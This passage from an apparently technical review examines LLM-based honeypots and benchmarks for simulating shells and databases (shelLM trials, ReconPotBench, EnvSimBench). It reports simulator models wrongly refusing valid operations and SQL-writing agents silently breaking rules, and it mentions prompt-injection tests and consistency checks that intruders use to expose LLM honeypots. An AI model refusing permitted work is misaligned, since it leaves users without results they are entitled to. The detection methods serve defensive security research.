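People never judged the MySQL service, because the trial with human attackers and the internet deployment both used only the shell. The nearest evidence comes from two other systems in the survey. SYNAPSE imitates a Linux terminal and a MySQL server with GPT-4o, and nearly 80% of 18 participants found it more realistic than a version with fixed responses. MySQL-Pot held attackers for longer than a similar honeypot without a language model. Neither result shows how often the database gave contradictory answers.

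### Eighty-nine attackers, half of them on a real machine

Sladić and colleagues ran a larger trial of the shell with a control group, which the 2023 evaluation had lacked. Participants in a university course on computer security each got a terminal on a web page, which was randomly connected to either shelLM or a real system running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. They knew they might be facing a honeypot, but not that a language model might be behind it. Their task was to steal a secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being caught. After the terminal disappeared, they said what they thought it had been and why.

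| | Said "honeypot" | Said "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| shelLM | 30 (69.8%) | 13 (30.2%) | 43 |
| Real Ubuntu | 30 (65.2%) | 16 (34.8%) | 46 |

The paper's summary emphasises that about 30% of the people on shelLM took it for a real system. But 65% of those on the real Ubuntu machine thought it was a honeypot. Altogether, 46 of the 89 answers were right, about as many as random guessing would give. People called shelLM a honeypot 4.6 percentage points more often than they did the real machine, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −15 to 24 points. The trial is therefore too small to show whether people can distinguish shelLM from Ubuntu.

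The written reasons suggest why so many people were wrong about Ubuntu. Participants mentioned the many files with tempting names, how easy the task was, and missing commands. Some of those on shelLM had noticed real consistency problems. One wrote that commands "worked only sometimes", and another had failed to set an alias, which is a user's own short name for a longer command. A real shell remembers a new alias without printing anything, so an alias is a good example of state that isn't visible on the screen. A third participant complained that `ps`, which lists processes, gave only part of an answer, but this may have been correct behavior, because `ps` without options lists only the processes of the current terminal.

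Sladić and colleagues suspect that the warning and the setting made everyone too suspicious. They guess that without this bias, about half of the participants would have called their machine real, and that more of those would have been in the Ubuntu group because some of shelLM's replies were obviously wrong. They say they don't know how to design a trial that would avoid the bias.

### Five days on the internet

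In February 2025, the team put ten copies of shelLM on the internet for five days. Anyone could log in with `admin` as both the user name and the password. Of 2,825 sessions, 151 were interactive and suitable for analysis. Sladić and colleagues report that shelLM replied correctly to 98.91% of 276 commands. This total seems to leave out the only human visitor, who typed seven commands and got one wrong reply. With that session included, shelLM replied correctly to 279 of 283 commands, or 98.6%.

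The high percentage is weak evidence of consistency. In 129 of the 151 sessions, an automated attacker tried to change a password once or transferred one file, and then left, so the model had no earlier replies to contradict. Another 21 sessions came from a variant of Mirai, a program that infects devices and makes them attack others, which sent its commands as a batch, seven per session on average. In the remaining session, a human looked around with commands such as `ls`, `ps` and `history`. That session's error rate of one wrong reply in seven is not far from the rate in the 2023 evaluation, but a single session can't confirm it.

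### What gives a simulation away

How often a reply looks wrong depends heavily on the commands. The survey cites an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which five graduate students rated more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 replies to 230 basic commands. The students found only 52% of the replies convincing. The figure was 81% in the shelLM evaluation, where people mostly typed common commands. Long commands and commands that combine several others caused the most trouble.

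In *HoneyLLM*, Guan, Cao and Zhu looked more closely at the kinds of error. They recorded attacks on real systems and gave the same commands to six language models with a basic prompt. Nearly all the models scored 100% on `chmod`, `rm`, `kill` and `cd`, but those commands normally print nothing, so these scores are weak evidence of state tracking. The most common error was a reply that contradicted the earlier session.

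In one transcript from Guan and colleagues, an attacker apparently downloads a program called `Mozi.7` and makes it executable, but trying to run it returns "No such file or directory". A real machine would normally start the program or report a format error. It can print the same message for a file that exists if the program needs a loader that isn't installed, so `ls` would be a better check for an intruder. In a clearer case, an attacker writes text to `/dev/.dabag` and tries to read it a few commands later, and GPT-3.5 reports that there is no such file. GPT-3.5 may have produced the error because it was the more familiar continuation for a file with such an odd name.

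In the same way, the model can allow a command it refused earlier. For example, an ordinary user might try to read `/etc/shadow`, which holds the encrypted passwords, and get "Permission denied". Ten commands later the same user tries again, and the model prints the file. A real machine checks the user and the permissions each time, so the second attempt also fails unless one of them has changed. The model makes no separate check, and its training data may include many transcripts in which a second attempt worked because the user had become root in between.

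In *GPTHoney*, Schroeder (2024) describes a similar case from his own live honeypot. A script that an attacker had downloaded failed to run at first but ran later. Schroeder doesn't say whether the attacker changed anything between attempts, so this may not have been a contradiction.

In a simulated shell, file listings, sizes and counts can disagree. Real programs calculate these values from the same stored files, so if `ls -l` gives the size of a text file as 214 bytes, `wc -c` also counts 214. A language model generates each number separately. In a hypothetical session, it might list the file at 214 bytes, show 180 bytes of text and report a count of 201. Models also process tokens rather than single characters, which makes exact counting difficult. Documented cases include Neal's session, where the model gave the size of "hi" as two bytes instead of three, and the disagreements between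 `/proc` and `/etc` in shelLM.

An intruder can test whether a shell is simulated by writing a random line to a file, asking for its checksum with `md5sum`, and calculating the same checksum on his own computer. On a real machine the two match. Computing an MD5 checksum takes at least 64 steps, each using the result of the last, so a model that answers without written working will almost certainly invent 32 characters in the right format. It may reproduce the checksum of a common word such as "hello" from its training text, so random text makes a better test. This example is an illustration, and none of the studies here reports an intruder doing this to a language model.

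**Mistyped commands that run.** A shell looks for a program with the exact name the user typed. Someone who types `unmae -a` instead of `uname -a` should see "command not found", but a language model can easily infer the intended command and may print the system's version. This probably happens because people want chatbots to understand them despite typing errors. This example is also an illustration, but Guan and colleagues thought the risk serious enough to tell their models not to correct misspelled commands.

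Models also reject valid commands. In another of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 answers a valid `curl` command, which downloads a file, with "command not found". Some real machines don't have `curl`, so this reply is inconsistent only if the program works earlier or later in the session. Guan and colleagues count it as an error because the real system ran the command, and the attack could not continue without it.

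A shell treats the first word of an English question as a command and usually fails to find it, but a chatbot may answer the question in prose. Most of the tests that the ordinary GPT-3.5 failed as a shell used prompt injection to check whether a language model was behind the terminal. The fine-tuned version did far better, which fits the idea that chat training causes such answers and further training on terminal output makes them less common. In three of the sessions on the internet, shelLM still printed unnecessary text at the end.

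A real shell answers `pwd` within milliseconds. A language model's delay depends on how much text it must read and write and how busy its server is. Bridges and colleagues report that *OHRA*, a honeypot for seven protocols, was sometimes unrealistically slow and sometimes unusually fast. Godburn (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Realistic Real-Time Linux Shell Honeypots*, also identifies delay as a serious weakness and finds that a locally run model, Llama 4 Maverick, is less affected than models reached over the internet. Delay alone is weak evidence of simulation, since cheap devices and poor connections are slow too. It is stronger evidence when it conflicts with the text, for example if a simulated MySQL client reports that a query took 0.00 seconds after the user has waited for three.

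Developers try to hide the delays by controlling when the text appears. *SBASH* (Neukirchen, 2025) recommends collecting the whole output before printing it, instead of printing it token by token as a chatbot does. That suits `ls` but not `ping`, which tests a connection and prints a line whenever a reply arrives. Schroeder's honeypot therefore waits a random 0.3 to 1.8 seconds before each line. But a real `ping` sends one request per second by default, so on a steady connection the lines appear about a second apart. If each line reports a travel time of around 20 milliseconds, the irregular pauses are inconsistent with those times.

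The model also has no clock. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) reports that earlier research found language models have trouble giving the correct date and time. An intruder could test for this by running `date` twice and comparing the difference with the time elapsed on his own watch. Some designs use ordinary code to handle `date`.

Some signs of a simulated shell would remain even if its output were perfectly consistent. When shelLM reports a download, it has not contacted any server, and an intruder who controls the server can see that no request arrived. Spammers used this method as early as 2004, with a program that asked a suspected decoy to connect back to them and checked whether it did. Interactive programs are also hard to simulate, because the editor `vim` redraws the screen after each keystroke and `top` keeps updating its list of processes,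 while a honeypot that returns one block of text per command can only show a static screen.

### How intruders recognise ordinary honeypots

Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a shell with ordinary code and a fixed fake file system, fails in more predictable ways. *What did I say to make you stop talking to me?* (Ullrich, 2024) examined about 10 million Cowrie sessions to find the last command before the attacker disconnected. By far the most common tried to read `/proc/self/exe`, which on Linux points to the running program. A real machine returns that program's contents, but Cowrie replied that the file did not exist. Another frequent last command was `which ls`, which should print the location of `ls` but printed nothing.

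The last command doesn't prove that the attacker recognised the honeypot. Some attack programs read an executable file to find a machine's processor type, and may disconnect if they can't determine it. A script may also have finished.

Ullrich's third example, `openssl passwd -1`, encrypts a password. Cowrie did not offer `openssl`. A language model could print a plausible line containing a salt (a short random string used in the calculation) and a result, but an intruder could use that salt to repeat the calculation and see that the result is wrong. This test would expose both kinds of honeypot, although an attacker who only checked whether some output appeared would not detect the language model.

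Every standard copy of an ordinary honeypot gives the same answers, so attackers can search for those answers automatically. The survey describes a study that used 20 such signatures to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Changing the default file system, messages and network services makes Cowrie harder to find, and Ullrich planned to correct the replies he had identified. A list of fixed answers is less useful against a language model, which generates a different machine for each visitor and rarely makes the same mistake in the same place. An intruder can still test its consistency by writing a file and asking for it later, or by comparing a file's size with its contents. Cowrie handles simple cases of this within a session because its code keeps a record of the files. It normally discards the visitor's changes between sessions, and improving on this was one aim of the replayed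 transcript in shelLM.

### How often intruders notice

Nobody has a reliable rate for either kind. In the trial with 89 people, 70% of those on shelLM called it a honeypot, but 65% of those on a real machine called that a honeypot too, and no group used Cowrie. The survey describes another trial, in which four security professionals attacked a real Ubuntu server and LIMBOSH, a honeypot that uses GPT-4o, and found LIMBOSH realistic. They didn't know that either might be a decoy, which avoids the problem of the warning, but four people are too few for a reliable rate.

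Session lengths offer indirect evidence of how convincing a honeypot is. Guan and colleagues ran theirs on the internet for three weeks in May 2024, filtering out scripts they recognised as simple scans. Sessions lasted an average of 5.83 commands with GPT-4o, 5.36 with Claude 3 Haiku and 4.37 with GPT-3.5, compared with 2.96 on Cowrie. Attackers may have stayed longer because they noticed less, or automated attacks may have got further because more of their commands seemed to work. Bridges and colleagues point out that a short session may equally mean that the attacker saw through the honeypot or that the attack was short. *Honeyval*, a test framework for simulated web servers, criticises the usual evaluations for being hard to repeat and often unlike real attacks.

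Bridges and colleagues doubt that a simulation can fool skilled people, mainly because it cannot download and run their files. They think a fixed honeypot is enough for simple scripts, since it is cheaper and the scripts barely react to its output. In their view, the best targets are attackers that are themselves language models and choose each command in response to the last output.

Some early evidence suggests that decoys can occupy such attackers. *Perry* (2025) ran ten trials for each of several defences against an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With decoys in the network, the attacker spent around 90% of its commands on them and never stole the data; without them, it succeeded in two trials out of ten. The experiment did not measure whether the attacker could spot a contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also well behind current models, and a stronger attacker could systematically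 compare file sizes, contents and checksums.

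## ReconPotBench: contradictions across three linked commands

People who type freely into a honeypot all try different commands, so their verdicts on two systems are hard to compare. *ReconPotBench* (November 2026) tests every system with the same commands and scores the output with an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. The benchmark has 1,032 chains of three Linux commands that imitate reconnaissance, the stage of an attack in which an intruder learns what kind of machine he has reached and what it is connected to.

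ReconPotBench has eight categories, such as open ports and routing tables, each with 129 chains of three commands. The researchers wrote the first command of every chain by hand and used GPT-5.4 to generate the other two. The first command queries the network, the second queries the related software, and the third queries the underlying hardware. They then ran all the commands on their own physical Linux machine and saved the results as reference outputs.

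Because GPT-5.4 was instructed to write non-destructive commands that gather information, a chain normally leaves the machine's files and settings unchanged. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the simulating model sticks to facts it has made up, and hardly tests state-changing operations.

Every language model gets the same prompt to act as a realistic machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and to keep details such as the network settings and running processes the same from round to round. The model never receives the reference outputs, so it has to invent most of the machine when it answers the first command. The evaluation is free-running because later rounds include the model's own earlier replies. AgentWorldBench, the test set that came with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, instead puts a real machine's past outputs before each prediction, so its higher scores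 are not comparable with ReconPotBench's.

### The three scores, and one chain

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gives three scores:

- **Authenticity** is 1 or 0 for each reply. The judge compares the reply with the reference output and decides whether the meaning, the type of information and the general form match.
- **Consistency** is 1 or 0 for a whole chain. The judge looks for named things such as IP addresses, ports, interfaces and process numbers, and a single unexplained change in any of them makes the score 0. It leaves out chains that contain no such things.
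- **Utility** is a whole number from 0 to 5 for a chain. It expresses how much an attacker would learn from the three replies together.

Only the authenticity judge sees the reference output. For consistency and utility, the judge has just the commands and the replies.

In one published chain, the first command's reference output shows an active wireless interface (a network connection) called `wlan0`, with its addresses. The second command prints the first five kernel settings for `wlan0`. The third, `ethtool -i wlan0`, looks up the driver. Its reference output lists `iwlwifi`, the driver for Intel's wireless cards, along with a firmware version and the card's location in the computer.

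Suppose a similar chain begins by listing all the interfaces. The table shows three made-up simulators and the scores the judge's instructions seem to call for.

| Simulator | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Authenticity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `wlan0` | settings for `wlan0` | a wireless driver | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B | only `eth0`, a wired interface | settings for `wlan0` | a wireless driver | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
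| C | only `eth0` | (nothing) | (nothing) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 or 0 |

Simulator C behaves as a real machine without `wlan0` would. Both follow-up commands discard error messages, so the correct output is blank. C loses two of its three points for authenticity because a blank reply doesn't match the reference, while Simulator B contradicts itself and still gets full marks. C also scores badly on utility, because the instructions rate empty replies lowest. Its consistency score is uncertain, because the judge must check that commands and replies agree, and the commands name an interface that C's machine does not have.

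The difficulty arises because the benchmark sets the follow-up commands in advance. A human intruder who saw `eth0` would then ask about `eth0`, but the benchmark's second command may name a device that the model never mentioned, which leaves the model with no good reply. The scores do not separate these chains from the rest, so it is unclear how often this happens. Rescoring only the chains in which the model's first reply contained the device named later would measure state drift more fairly.

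### Results

The team tested Cowrie and 23 configurations of language models, ten closed and 13 open. A selection:

| System | Authenticity by round | Average | Consistency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.21, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.33, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.94 |
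| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 3.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 2.83 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 0.15, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no thinking | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

Cowrie was consistent in 45% of the chains and the language models in 7% to 21%. With about a thousand chains per system, chance moves a score of 11% by roughly 2 percentage points either way. The order of the closed models on consistency therefore means little, but chance cannot explain the gap between them and Cowrie.

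These consistency scores are very low. If each of the two later replies in a chain independently had a 95% chance of fitting what came before, about 90% of the chains would be consistent. Under the same assumption, Sonnet's score of 0.11 implies a chance of about 33% per reply. Models may be that inconsistent, but devices that appear only in the follow-up commands probably explain part of the low scores.

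Authenticity is also low, but it measures how closely replies match those of one particular computer, which is narrower than realism. Many replies from another real machine, such as a wired server, would also fail to match. According to the abstract, honeypots based on language models outperform Cowrie in authenticity. All ten closed models do, but eight of the 23 configurations score below Cowrie's 0.17. The body of the paper does not make this claim for open models in general.

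The abstract also reports that authenticity declines as the interaction gets longer. The third reply scores lower than the first in 22 of the 23 configurations, but the third command is always about hardware, so the drop could come from the topic rather than the length of the transcript. Cowrie's score also falls, from 0.21 to 0.15, although its code does not reread a growing transcript. In three of Sonnet's eight categories, authenticity peaks in the second or third round. It rises steadily from 0.26 to 0.35 for the states of network connections, goes from 0.24 to 0.64 and back to 0.16 for ARP tables, and goes from 0.14 to 0.34 and then down to 0.05 for routing tables. Giving each model the third command in a fresh session, or after the reference outputs of the first two, would separate the two explanations.

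The open models scored only 0.07 to 0.21 on consistency even with random sampling switched off. In the deletion tests by Tang and colleagues, models also lost state without random sampling.

Three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model ran both with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Thinking roughly halved the consistency of the smallest, from 0.19 to 0.10. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 0.12 to 0.13, and the 14-billion-parameter version stayed at 0.13. Authenticity and utility showed no steady gain either. The proofs that written steps help with state tracking concern long series of updates, so they don't conflict with these results, where there is almost nothing to update. The open models' limit of 1,024 generated tokens per reply may also have affected the results, because some replies may have ended early if the reasoning counted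 towards it. All three Qwen3 models are small, and none of the 23 configurations is as recent as the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models tested on StateBench.

### Where Sonnet contradicts itself

The paper breaks the scores down by category only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Category | Authenticity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Matching connections to processes | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| States of network connections | 0.30 | 0.20 |
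| Open ports and listening services | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Versions of services | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Network interfaces and IP addresses | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Routing table | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| DNS settings | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ARP cache and MAC addresses | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The ARP cache is a table that matches the IP addresses of nearby devices to their MAC addresses, which identify network cards. A score of 0.01 in this category means that about one chain in 129 was consistent. Yet Sonnet's authenticity score in the same category, 0.35, is among its best. Scoring each reply separately would have made Sonnet look about equally good at ARP tables and at matching connections to processes.

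According to the abstract, network relationships are harder to preserve than explicit items such as ports. This conclusion rests on one model, and the category with the best consistency is itself about a relationship, which process owns which connection. Two other explanations seem at least as likely. First, port numbers follow conventions, such as 22 for SSH and 80 for web servers, so a model can produce the right number without using its earlier output, whereas MAC addresses are arbitrary and must be copied exactly. Second, the four lowest categories are also those in which a follow-up command would most naturally name a particular interface, so they may contain the most chains like the one that simulator C had no way to pass.

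### How reliable the judge is

Two graduate researchers checked the judge on 416 of Sonnet's chains, 52 from each category. They agreed with it on 90.87% of the authenticity scores, 97.36% of the consistency scores and 91.35% of the utility scores.

The figure for consistency should be compared with a baseline. Sonnet's score was 0.11, so if the humans found roughly the same share of chains consistent, a judge that always answered "inconsistent" would agree with their labels about 89% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) explains why plain agreement is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. In one of its examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. A judge that catches 76% of the violations is right 85% of the time overall, while another that catches only 57% is right 90% of the time, because it raises fewer false alarms on the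 many harmless responses.

One common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Two raters who each say "consistent" at random for 11% of the chains agree on

0.11² + 0.89² ≈ 0.80

of them. Kappa for the consistency judge is then

(0.974 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.87

which is high. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much larger corrections for 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat models, where raw agreement overstated the corrected figure by 34 to 41 percentage points. Here the difference is only about 11 points.

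The judge's errors on Sonnet are also too few to change the result. The judge and the human labels agree on 97.36% of the 416 chains and differ on 11, and the judge presumably labeled about 46 chains consistent. Sonnet's score by the human labels would be about 0.14 if the judge wrongly rejected all 11 and about 0.08 if it wrongly accepted them, both far below Cowrie's 0.45.

The check has two weaknesses. Its template asked the researchers for an independent judgment but listed the judge's score among the materials they received, so they may have known the answer before deciding. And it covered only Sonnet. Collot and colleagues show that if a judge accepts a share TPR of the truly consistent chains and a share FPR of the inconsistent ones, it reports a difference between two systems as

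measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Sonnet's 11 disputed chains imply that the factor in brackets is at least about 0.8, so the judge's errors would shrink real differences by about a fifth at most. The formula works only if the judge makes the same errors on both systems. That is plausible for two large language models but doubtful for Cowrie, because its replies look quite different and nobody checked the judge on them.

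### Why Cowrie scores higher

The abstract puts Cowrie's better consistency down to its "rigid templated behavior". The results section is more careful and mentions its limited commands and replies only as a possible contribution. Oosterhof (2026), in *cowrie Documentation*, describes what these limits look like. Cowrie leaves out many commands, because writing all of them in Python would not be worth the effort. Some of those it does have, such as `lscpu`, which describes the processor, just print a fixed text file. Most files in its fake file system have a name, an owner and a size but no contents. (Cowrie also has an experimental mode in which a language model writes the replies, but the paper clearly describes the ordinary one.)

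Fixed text doesn't change between commands, and a short reply gives the judge less to compare. Cowrie has the lowest utility of all 24 systems, 0.66 out of 5. A program that answered every command with an error would never contradict itself, though the judge might exclude some of its chains because they contain nothing to track. The main results don't list how many chains were excluded for each system, so Cowrie's 0.45 may be based on fewer than 1,032 chains.

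The two most consistent language models, SecGPT-1.5B and the smallest Qwen3 without thinking, also give an attacker very little information. This fits the same explanation, but giving little information doesn't guarantee consistency. Hunyuan-7B has a utility of only 1.18 and is consistent in just 12% of its chains.

Cowrie's score of only 0.45 is odd, because ordinary code does not lose information it has already printed. Some of its contradictions may be real. Cowrie stores the output of `lscpu` separately from `/proc/cpuinfo`, which also describes the processor, so someone can easily edit one and forget the other. Other failures may come from follow-up commands that name devices Cowrie's machine doesn't have, or from the judge. Both problems would also lower the language models' scores.

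Running the consistency judge on the reference outputs would show how often it raises false alarms, because those outputs come from a real computer and nearly every chain should score 1. The results don't include this check. In the trial with 89 people, a similar control group changed how the main result should be interpreted.

The benchmark also does not test the remedy that should help most, a stored record of the machine's state. All 23 configurations worked from the transcript alone, and the paper acknowledges that its scores do not show what the same models could do with such a record. Bridges and colleagues found that a component for managing state is becoming standard in honeypots based on language models. A fair test would give every system the same initial description of the host, including `wlan0`, so that the follow-up commands refer to devices that exist. It could then compare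 a model that has this description in its prompt with one whose record is updated by separate code.

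## EnvSimBench: predicting what an operation changes in stored records

The language models tested on ReconPotBench had no stored record of the machine's state, so their errors could come from losing track of it or from not knowing how a command changes it. *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests only for the second problem. It gives a model the complete current state, one operation, and the code that carries it out. The model must predict the reply and every change to the stored records.

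EnvSimBench resembles the text-game test by Wang and colleagues, but its simulated systems are closer to databases. One tracks securities and fund holdings, and another stores one-time passwords and login sessions. All come from EnvScaler, an earlier project that automatically builds practice environments for AI agents.

To collect operations, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini act as an agent in 191 of these environments for up to 30 steps each, and saved the records before and after every step. They picked 400 operations from 167 environments. Of the 400 operations, 20 fail, 80 succeed without changing anything, and 300 make 1 to 12 changes. The correct answers come from running the code, so the scores don't depend on an LLM judge. Every prediction starts from the correct records, so the evaluation is teacher-forced.

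Each prediction gets two scores, both either 1 or 0. Feedback Match is 1 if the predicted reply is identical to the real one, character for character. Config Match is 1 if the predicted changes turn the old records into exactly the new ones. With the transition function T and the observation function O from the start of this reference, and Δ̂ for the predicted list of changes, the conditions are

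Feedback Match: ô = O(s, a)

Config Match: apply(Δ̂, s) = T(s, a)

Config Match gives no credit for a partly correct list of changes, so a model that gets eleven of twelve right scores 0.

### One order, four changes

This made-up example has the same form as the benchmark's samples. A shop sells a product, P7, for 20 euros and has five units in stock. Order O31 is a draft order for two of them. An agent calls `confirm_order("O31")`. The code calculates the total, subtracts the two units from stock, changes the order's status and adds a line to a log. It then returns "Order O31 confirmed".

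| Record | Before | Correct result | A model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of P7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Total of O31 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Status of O31 | draft | confirmed | confirmed |
| Log | (empty) | "O31: 2 × P7" | (empty) |

Suppose the model also predicts the reply "Order O31 confirmed". Its Feedback Match is 1 and its Config Match is 0. The model correctly predicted the two changes that concern the order itself but missed the two side effects elsewhere in the records.

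The mistake isn't visible in the reply. If another customer orders four of P7, the real shop rejects the order because only three are left. A simulator that continues from the predicted records still has five, so it accepts the order with a reply that looks normal. An agent that trains on this simulator can learn to sell goods that the shop doesn't have.

### What a database must refuse or undo

Order numbers in the shop have to be unique. Database designers usually enforce this by making the number the table's primary key, a value that no two rows may share. If an agent tries to add a second order with the number 31, MySQL returns an error that begins `ERROR 1062 (23000): Duplicate entry '31'`, and the table doesn't change. A simulator must check the new number against every existing order, including those never shown on the screen.

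Agents are likely to break such rules if they haven't been told about them. In an experiment from *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote statements in SQL, the standard database language, to make six changes that were each subject to a rule. When the prompt did not mention the rules, every statement would have silently broken one. A real database rejects such a statement only if its designer has built in the rule as a constraint. A simulator therefore needs to know which constraints exist and enforce all of them and no others.

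On EnvSimBench, all seven models correctly predicted no changes for all 20 operations that fail. This is weak evidence that they can identify operations that should fail, because a model that always predicted no changes would also get all 20 right. The appendix also shows models refusing operations that should succeed. In one, the agent marks as completed a task that the records in the prompt list as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro that another task had to come first, and MiniMax-M2.7 that the task did not exist. In another, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than 11 days apart, and the other three models rejected them because of ordinary latitudes such as 38.75.

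A database must also be able to cancel changes it has already made. Suppose an agent uses a transaction to take two items of P7 out of stock and create an order, but picks the number of an existing order by mistake. In MySQL with its default settings, the session would go like this:

| Statement | Reply | Stock of P7 as this user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| `START TRANSACTION` | OK | 5 |
| `UPDATE products SET stock = stock - 2 WHERE id = 7` | OK, one row changed | 3 |
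| `INSERT INTO orders (id, product, quantity) VALUES (31, 7, 2)` | error: duplicate entry | 3 |
| `ROLLBACK` | OK | 5 |

MySQL cancels only the refused `INSERT`, so the stock stays at 3 until the agent rolls back the transaction. PostgreSQL instead rejects every further query until the transaction ends. If the agent queries the stock right after the error, the correct response is therefore 3 in MySQL and an error message in PostgreSQL.

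A rollback also leaves some changes in place. If the database numbers orders automatically and the cancelled transaction used number 32, the next order normally gets 33. A simulator that restored an exact copy of the earlier state would wrongly reuse 32. EnvSimBench covers one operation at a time, so it can't test a rollback of several operations.

### Results for seven models

The researchers first ran seven large models without thinking mode. The table gives percentages, and its last column covers the 150 operations with five or more changes.

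| Model | Feedback Match, nothing changes | Config Match, nothing changes | Feedback Match, something changes | Config Match, something changes | Config Match, five or more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83 | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 | 9.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
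| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

Config Match was between 97% and 100% in every subgroup when the operation changed nothing, but between 10% and 23% when it changed something. Over all 400 operations, the models scored 32.5% to 42.3%, while always predicting no changes would score 25%.

The order of the top five models means little, because only five operations out of 300 separate the first from the fifth. Some results for operations with seven to 12 changes are even less certain, because they rest on only four to six samples each, so one answer moves the score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge this and later added a larger set, with 100 operations for each number of changes from zero to 12. On this set, Config Match still fell as the number of changes rose,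 so the small samples don't explain the drop. It was 53% to 81% with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five.

### Right replies with wrong records

The mistake in the shop example is common. According to the paper's main text, DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave the right reply in 50% to 64% of their failures on operations with three or more changes. The paper's tables imply higher figures, from about 61% for Gemini to 79% for GLM-5 on operations with three to six changes. On operations with three changes in the larger set, DeepSeek gave the right reply 100 times out of 100 but never got the records right. Such extreme scores may mean that many of those operations are similar.

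Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 rarely combined a right reply with wrong records, mainly because their formatting often made their replies count as wrong. Where the program returned an error message inside a structured reply, Sonnet often printed only the message, such as "Security not found". Feedback Match counts this as a wrong reply, so Sonnet scored only 15% on the failed operations even though it got all of their records right.

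*EnvSimBench* suggests that these two models may be safer for training agents, because a monitor for wrong replies would detect more of their mistakes. This is doubtful because the formatting differs whether or not the records are correct, so it is weak evidence of an error in them. A monitor also needs the real reply for comparison, and anyone who can get that from the real program has less need for a simulator.

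### How much of the drop comes from exact matching

Config Match also requires a match on some values that no simulator could predict, such as a clock time in a log line or in a new record's key. An invented time would do no harm in a live session.

The appendix reports how often such values appear. For the six models it lists, 23% to 28% of failures with three or more changes involved a time or another value generated when the program runs. For GPT-5.4, that is about 57 of 202 failures, out of 250 operations. One can correct for this in two ways:

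| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Config Match as measured, three or more changes | 19% | 8% |
| Leaving out failures that involve such a value | 25% | 10% |
| Counting all of those failures as correct | 42% | 30% |

The last row is an upper limit, and probably far too high, because it also leaves out every other error in the same operations. Gemini failed on about 47 operations of this kind and the other five models on 55 to 58, so models could apparently work out some of the values. Unpredictable values therefore account for at most about a quarter of the failures. The rest are errors about things the model could in principle have derived from the records and the code.

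Two operations in the appendix show both kinds of error. The first checks a one-time password and changes five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen identified all five fields and got only the time wrong, by 34 seconds. Each of the other six models got the time and at least one other field wrong, and one of them, GPT-5.4, predicted no changes.

The second operation returns a piece of equipment, which changes four fields and adds a log record under an automatically generated key. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right and seems to have failed only because of the key. Claude, Gemini, GLM-5 and MiniMax all gave the equipment the same plausible status that does not appear in the code. This was a genuine error, since GPT-5.4 found the correct status.

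The all-or-nothing scoring also lowers the results. In the larger set, Gemini scored 81% with one change. If errors were independent, this would predict

0.81² ≈ 66% with two changes

0.81⁵ ≈ 35% with five changes

but Gemini's actual scores were 39% and 5%. Operations with several changes must therefore contain harder changes, or the errors must depend on each other in some other way. Part of the reason is probably side effects. In the original set, when an operation with three or more changes added something new, such as a log record, the models left it out in 68% to 79% of their failures.

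The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. On the larger set, Gemini scored 24% on operations with seven changes but 5% on those with five. The appendix explains a similar rise in the original set. Every operation with seven or more changes that at least one model got right either repeated a simple pattern or filled in several fields of one record from values in the request. For example, the models did well on an operation that blocked a rental property from 1 to 10 May, which adds ten records that differ only in the date. The paper's term "state-change cliff" is therefore somewhat misleading. A database statement that marks 500 orders as shipped may be easier to simulate than one that confirms a single order but has four different effects.

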